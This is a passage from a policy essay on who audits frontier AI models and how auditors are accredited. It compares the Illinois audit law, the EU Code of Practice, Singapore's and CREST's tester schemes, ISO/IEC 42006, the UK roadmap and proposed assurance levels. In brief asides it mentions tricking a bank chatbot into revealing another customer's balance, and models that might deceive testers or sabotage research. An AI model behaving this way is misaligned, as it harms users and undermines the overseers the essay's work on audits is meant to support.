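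A developer may redact trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must generally describe and justify what it removed. The auditor has no right to dispute a redaction publicly, and the developer may require the auditor to keep information confidential. METR has better terms on redactions in its contract with Anthropic, which allows METR to say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

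The Act bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the audit's result. Owning shares would clearly break the first rule, but the Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it's less clear whether a commercial partnership like the one between Accenture and Anthropic would. The developer still chooses its auditor every year and can drop one it finds too strict. The studies of factory auditors suggest that letting a company choose its auditor does more harm than having it pay. The Act doesn't limit how long one auditor can serve or set a cooling-off period for auditor staff who used to work for the developer, though the audit report must disclose any conflicts of interest.

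### A federal alternative

Federal testing of frontier models still depends on CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed the three similar state laws as the basis for a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

Under the Illinois law, a developer may declare that it will instead follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has recognised as equivalent. The federal rules must require incident reporting and independent audits at least as strict as those in Illinois, so guidance that only recommended audits wouldn't qualify. A developer that makes this declaration and then breaks the federal rules also breaks the Illinois law. Congress could still override the state laws directly.

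### Qualified evaluators under the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary. Developers of general-purpose AI can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act, or they can show this in another way (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The European Commission was due to start enforcing the Act's rules for these developers on 2 August 2026.

The Code's safety chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, covers the models that pose the greatest risks. Teams that evaluate these models must combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk, such as biological weapons. The Code gives three examples of suitable qualifications:

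- a PhD, recognised publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk
- having designed an evaluation method for the risk that is published, and either peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years' work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is new, equivalent experience from studying it or from a neighbouring one

The allowance for new fields avoids the problem that notified bodies face with a new kind of implant, when hardly anyone has the two years' experience that device law requires. But the allowance is vague about what counts as equivalent, and the Code leaves that decision to the developer.

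An outside evaluator must have significant expertise in the risk, experience evaluating models, proper information security and, if it needs confidential information, an agreement to protect it. The developer judges whether an evaluator meets these requirements. If it looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one, for instance after a public call that stays open for 20 business days, it may go ahead without one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. A developer that didn't want outside evaluators could set its requirements high and report that nobody met them.

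interface, a European think tank, had proposed a four-week search before any exemption. It also wanted the EU's AI Office to run a clear accreditation scheme for evaluators. The Code adopted something close to the search but has no accreditation scheme. With one, the AI Office could have pointed to a list of accredited evaluators when a developer said it had found nobody.

The Code also exempts a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. Broadly, the model must score no higher on tests of general and dangerous abilities, and the developer must not know of any change likely to make it riskier. The exemption suits minor releases but won't normally cover a new flagship model, which is designed to score higher.

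Evaluators must get "adequate" access to the model, including "as appropriate" its internal activations, raw outputs and written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. A developer that withholds activations must therefore be able to argue that the evaluation didn't need them, which is better than leaving access to the developer's goodwill. But the developer makes that judgement first, and an evaluator who hasn't seen the activations may find it hard to show that they would have mattered.

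The Code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, far longer than outside evaluators got with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also bars developers from storing or analysing what evaluators type into a model, or its answers, without the evaluators' permission. A test loses much of its value once the developer has seen the questions and could train the next model on them.

The Code doesn't specify who pays an independent evaluator, but the evaluator must have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. This is probably stricter than the Illinois ban on financial interests. If ordinary fees don't count as a financial interest, an evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer could satisfy the Illinois rule but would struggle to qualify as independent under the Code.

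### Accrediting testers of everyday AI

In Singapore, an outside body checks the testers. The AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched its accreditation programme on 14 October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026), the programme began with five firms: the Singapore arm of the accounting firm PwC, AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, Resaro and Vulcan.

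*Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that the foundation assesses each firm's testing competence, track record, capacity to deliver and finances. In the technical assessment, the foundation picks the specific tests a firm says it can do and checks them against guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for applications built on language models. Accreditation covers only those tests.

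According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, an accredited firm's report doesn't guarantee that a product is safe. The report also doesn't cover later updates to the product, risks that emerge after the test, or risks that arise when the client connects the product to other systems.

The programme charges no fees, and accreditation lasts 12 months. To renew, a firm must show that it has kept up, and the foundation can change its requirements between renewals. The need for this was clear at the launch event, where IMDA also published a starter kit for AI agents, nine months after the kit for language model applications. Under an ordinary accreditation cycle, the first five firms might not have been reassessed until 2028.

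The programme also has a commercial purpose. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) says the aim is to build a pipeline of competent testing firms. Applicants must show a commitment to doing business in Singapore, and the foundation introduces accredited firms to possible customers. This helps a young industry, but an accreditor that promotes the firms it approves has a reason not to withdraw that approval.

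CREST, a not-for-profit organisation of cybersecurity companies, takes a similar approach for security specialists. In August 2026 it launched a standard called Security Testing of AI. According to *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026), CREST assesses a firm's technical expertise, its testers' competence, its methods, tools and quality controls, and the evidence behind its conclusions.

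The standard covers the whole system around a model, so CREST expects testers to examine the model's instructions, data sources, memory and connections to other software. For example, if a bank's chatbot can look up customers' accounts, a tester who only tries to make it say something offensive would miss the more serious question of whether a customer can trick it into showing someone else's balance.

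To be accredited for AI testing, a firm must already hold CREST's accreditation for penetration testing or apply for both together. This is sensible for testing a bank's chatbot, because most of the weaknesses lie in ordinary software. It would be much less suitable for a group that studies whether models can help design a pathogen. CREST developed the standard with its own members, so the companies that will seek accreditation helped to write the requirements. This is a weakness, but it also means the requirements were written with people who know the work. The same is true of the group that maintains the list of attacks on smart cards.

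Neither scheme gives testers a right of access, so the client that requests a test decides how much the tester sees. This is tolerable when a bank is worried about its own chatbot, but not when a developer is trying to satisfy the public.

### Certifying how a company manages AI

A company can get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates, in addition to those in ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems.

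The new standard has clauses on general technical competence, how to work out which specific technical skills an audit needs, and how auditors demonstrate their knowledge and experience. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) describes a new certification market with specific competence criteria for certifiers' staff. Accreditors can assess certifiers against the standard, so it fits into the existing chain from accreditor to certifier to company. It is the only one of these arrangements in which an established accreditation body checks whoever does the auditing.

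These auditors check only whether a company has sound procedures for its AI and follows them, so a developer could hold a valid certificate while releasing a model with a dangerous ability that its procedures failed to catch. PIP also had an approved quality system. An auditor with this competence could do part of the Illinois audit, especially the assessment of internal controls, but meeting the standard isn't meant to show that an auditor can test a frontier model.

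### Britain's preference for certifying people

The British government considered several of these routes before choosing one. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes an industry with an estimated 524 companies and 12,500 employees, and says the quality of what they sell is unclear. Some certificates in AI assurance exist, but no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditor, issues them. The government weighed three options:

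| Option | What it would show | The government's reasons for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Certify or register individuals | This person has the right skills and follows professional standards | It needs qualifications and training that don't yet exist, and the boundaries of the profession are unclear |
| Certify processes | This way of testing for bias, for example, is sound | It is slow and costly, services vary from client to client, and a certificate could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist |
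| Accredit firms | This firm does its work competently and impartially | Services vary too much for general requirements, and there are few technical standards to assess firms against |

The government thought focusing on individuals was the most promising option in the near term, but that setting up a regulated profession immediately would be premature. It planned a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to map the information that assurance firms need from their clients. Certification or registration would come later, perhaps starting with auditors. For firms, it thought the most feasible step was accredited certification of their management systems, and noted that UKAS was piloting accreditation for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001.

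Research for the roadmap with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found that firms mostly train their auditors themselves. Existing courses are of little practical use to auditors, and the relevant ones are expensive. Courses in cybersecurity, data science and internal audit each teach part of the job, but newcomers have no clear route into the profession.

There are good reasons to start with individuals in a field where competence depends on a few people. When a certified auditor changes jobs, she takes the qualification with her, and the firm she leaves can no longer claim it. But the government's objection to certifying processes also applies to people, because an examiner has to decide what the right answer is. NIST can examine testers of cryptographic modules because a federal standard sets out what they must check. An examination in frontier AI evaluation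 could reasonably cover statistics, keeping test environments sealed and the known ways in which tests go wrong, but not yet how to establish that a model isn't deceiving its testers.

### Four levels of assurance

None of these schemes rates how much confidence an audit report deserves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. The levels measure how much an auditor had to take on trust, so a high level doesn't mean a company is safe.

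At AAL-1, auditors have a limited time to examine one system. If a developer claims its safeguards stop users from getting help with biological weapons, auditors might spend a few weeks trying to defeat those safeguards, while accepting the company's word that customers get the same version. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the company as a whole. They might read internal records to find out who can use versions without safeguards and who can switch the safeguards off.

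AAL-3 relies even less on trust. At AAL-4, verification is continuous, and the auditors can rule out significant deception by the company, such as giving them a safer model than the one it sells. Brundage and colleagues say that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They regard AAL-1 as the peak of current practice.

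METR's November assessment at Anthropic has some features of AAL-2, because METR used private data to check a claim about the whole company's work. But because of the redactions, readers have to trust METR on points that METR could check for itself. The levels describe what the auditor can conclude more than how much of the reasoning others can follow.

People may also mistake a low level for approval, as they could with the Windows certificate that assumed friendly users. Brundage and colleagues want reports to state their assumptions, and want a conclusion to lapse automatically once an assumption no longer holds, for example when the developer changes the model.

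### Finding enough auditors

Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow quickly without losing quality. They call for credible oversight of auditors, funding for pilot audits, and research that makes AI systems easier to audit. An organisation that lacks the expertise could subcontract or join a consortium. An accounting firm could examine a developer's governance while an evaluator such as METR tests its models. Automating routine checks would leave people more time for the other checks.

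EU device law requires a notified body to know enough to judge its outside experts' work, which suggests a similar condition for the consortium idea. An accounting firm that led such an audit and signed the report would need someone on its own staff who could tell whether the model tests were sound.

Experienced auditors also have to train the new ones, which limits how fast the field can grow. Suppose $N_0$ people can lead a frontier AI audit today, each trains $r$ newcomers a year, and a share $q$ leaves each year. After $t$ years the number is

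$$N_t = N_0(1 + r - q)^t$$

If 50 people each train one newcomer a year and a fifth of the group leaves each year, there will be about 290 people after three years. If each trains only one newcomer every two years, there will be about 110, or about 170 if nobody leaves. The starting number is invented, but the proportions would be the same for any other. Training faster makes the biggest difference, but it is also the most likely way to lose quality, because it fills audit teams with beginners.

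The independence rules that Brundage and colleagues propose would slow growth further. They want cooling-off periods for people who move from developers to auditors and for people who move the other way, which EU device law doesn't require. They also want auditors to disclose financial relationships, standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a friendly auditor, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. Many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for one of a few developers, so a long cooling-off period would keep some of the best auditors away from the company they know best. That loss is probably worth accepting for the person who leads an audit, but less clearly so for a specialist on the team.

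Some of the paper's contributors work for METR and Apollo Research, which would probably carry out such audits, and one works for the product-testing company UL Solutions. They have a professional interest in more auditing, but they also know from experience what current assessments lack.

### Whether to accredit now

One of the two main arguments for waiting to accredit AI testers is that accreditation fixes methods too early. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard for benchmarking generative AI and attacking it to find weaknesses, which was still a proposal in April 2026. According to the UK roadmap, certification is static and makes it harder for firms to update their methods. If an accreditor had approved METR for its original set of tasks, METR would have had a reason to keep using them after models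 could do nearly all of them.

Another argument against accreditation is that it favours established firms. Singapore asks for a track record and sound finances, and CREST asks for a second accreditation. A large firm such as PwC can easily meet these conditions, but three researchers with a new way to detect deception may not. The UK roadmap noted that cost and delay already put many companies off Common Criteria certification.

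Supporters of immediate accreditation respond that without it, nothing screens out unqualified testers. Before CREST's scheme, buyers had few ways to tell specialists in AI security from firms "simply claiming expertise", as IoT Insider put it. The UK roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum estimate that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. Accreditation would also make developers more willing to share secrets, according to interface, and the chip industry's experience supports this.

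Singapore's scheme partly answers both objections to early accreditation. It accredits a firm for particular tests and for only a year, so an outdated method doesn't stay accredited for long, and a small firm with one good test can apply without paying a fee. The requirement for a track record is still a barrier. A provision like the EU Code's "equivalent experience" could help, since three researchers who had designed a widely used test elsewhere could count that work towards their new firm's experience.

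Frontier developers are expert buyers, unlike a bank buying a chatbot test, and don't need a certificate to recognise a good evaluator. METR, for example, has built its reputation by publishing its methods and results. A supporter of waiting could cite this as a reason to delay accreditation, but an expert buyer can just as easily recognise an evaluator who won't find much. Accreditation would mainly serve the regulators, investors and members of the public who rely on an evaluator's report but had no part in choosing the evaluator.

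An accreditor has to know more than the applicant, or at least enough to spot its mistakes. That is realistic for chatbot tests, because an assessor can give the firm a system with known weaknesses and see which ones it finds. It is harder for tests of whether a model might sabotage its developer's research, because almost everyone qualified to assess the applicants works for one of them or for a developer. Early accreditation in that area could still cover what doesn't depend on the testing method, such as information security, financial independence and the ability to keep a test environment sealed, but it would have to state clearly that it didn't cover the tests themselves.
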